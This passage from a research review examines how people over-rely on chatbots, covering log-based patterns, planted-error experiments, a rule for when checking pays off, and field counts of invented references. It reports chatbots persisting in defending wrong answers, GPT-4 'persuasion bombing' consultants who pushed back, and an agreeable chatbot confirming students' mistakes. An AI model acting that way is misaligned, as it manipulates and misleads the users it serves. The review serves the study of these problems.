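| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task page at the start |
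| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked several items alone |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small changes in particular places |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, then questioned the chatbot | Not found |

The last pattern, seen in only nine people, is the most relevant to persuasion. They had doubts and asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but still scored high on over-reliance. One participant who had argued with the chatbot wrote that "it convinced me".

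Asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor check if it just produces more arguments. These participants used a chatbot that had been instructed to persist, but the problem may also arise without such instructions. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which GPT-4 defended its answers more intensely the harder people pushed back.

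### How well the patterns predicted over-reliance

The study doesn't show how accurately anyone could pick out an over-reliant user from a log. The researchers kept a cluster only if its average score in the data used for clustering was within 0.15 of its average in separate test data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. These checks show that the clusters are somewhat stable, but the second is easy to pass with small samples. The researchers say they had too little data to build a predictive model.

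The number of windows makes the dataset look larger than it is. A new ten-second window started every second, so a 15-minute task gives 891 windows per person, nearly all overlapping with their neighbours, but only one score.

Some of the patterns also measure nearly the same thing as the score, because anyone who pastes whole paragraphs from a chatbot will paste the errors in them. With an accurate chatbot, pasting this way would be efficient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly. Such a system would detect heavy reliance whether the AI was right or wrong. Repeating the tasks with an error-free chatbot would show how often it raised a false alarm.

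In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) instead coded logs by hand. Twenty-four students debugged two machine learning models, one with a chatbot that tended to agree with their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers divided each log into stretches of work with a single goal and classified each stretch as over-reliance, under-reliance, appropriate reliance on the chatbot or on oneself, or discussion of concepts. Two coders agreed fairly well on a sample of the logs (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

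Students spent 47.4% of their time over-relying on the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. They achieved about 5% of the possible improvement in their models with the agreeable chatbot and 49% with the other, yet rated the two about equally reliable.

The difference in over-reliance follows partly from the coding rules. A stretch counted as over-reliance only if the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student then acted on it, and the correcting chatbot gave students few chances to over-rely in this sense. The result is good evidence that agreeable chatbots can do harm, but it doesn't show how readily students would have accepted a wrong confirmation from the correcting chatbot. The false trust share similarly depends on the AI's accuracy.

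### When checking isn't worth the effort

Checking takes time, and people often use chatbots to save time. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Another often checked links when using the information for "a consequential task".

A simple rule captures this trade-off. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the cost of acting on the error and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

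p × d × L > k

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average if more than about 10% of answers are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, it saves time only when an undetected error would waste more than about five hours.

By this rule, a person could sensibly skip checks with their usual chatbot but do badly in a planted-error experiment. The sneezing task, based on a 700-word article, had 11 errors, far more than people would expect in a good summary. Participants also had little financial reason to check, since their payment didn't depend on accuracy, although the researchers warned that they might pay less to anyone who didn't take part seriously. If looking up each travel detail took one minute, checking all 20 planted errors would have taken longer than the whole task. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that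 some of the behaviour they recorded may have been sensible time management.

People may also read less closely when an AI is usually right, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect the errors of more capable models to be harder to detect. For both reasons, tests with planted errors could underestimate how often people accept real ones. But a tight time limit and a chatbot that never backs down could make people accept more errors than usual.

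The plausibility of the errors matters just as much, because researchers can raise the score by choosing subtler errors or lower it by choosing more obvious ones. The share of planted errors that people keep is therefore not an estimate of how often they accept false statements in daily life, and is more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot that make the same errors. Researchers could also vary the number of errors between participants and use mistakes that models have made on their own.

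### Evidence from ordinary use

Field data can show how often people check answers when nobody has planted errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. A language model classified each message. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases. In the rest, they continued without visible doubt.

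The remaining 71.3% is not a wrong acceptance rate, because Biswas and Lin didn't know which answers were wrong. They also couldn't see checks people made outside the chat, and their data leave out people who took an answer and never wrote back. A human reviewer confirmed 89% of a sample of messages labelled as checking and 92% of those labelled as disputing, but nobody measured how many messages of either kind the classifier missed.

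The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% were flagged as appealing to research, experts or another authority, and correcting for the detector's mistakes lowers that estimate to about 21%. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Even when sources are available, people seldom open them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's sources had the highest click rate of any system tested, at about 12%.

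*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, used a language model to code 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's own model, for 11 behaviours. The conversations came from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Polished work may discourage questions, but Anthropic notes that users may have tested the code or checked the document elsewhere. Like Biswas and Lin's data, these figures measure checking that is visible in the conversation, not whether users accepted wrong answers.

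The closest thing to a planted-error study in the field is a count of references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some titles had always been impossible to find because of typing errors or database gaps, so they used the rate before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints on bioRxiv to 1.91% in papers on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

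Many of these references also got past editors and reviewers. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

This count shows that false AI output reaches finished work on a large scale, but it can't give a wrong-acceptance rate either, because that would require knowing how many invented references authors removed before submitting their papers. It also doesn't show that anyone found the references convincing, since some authors may have pasted them in without reading them.
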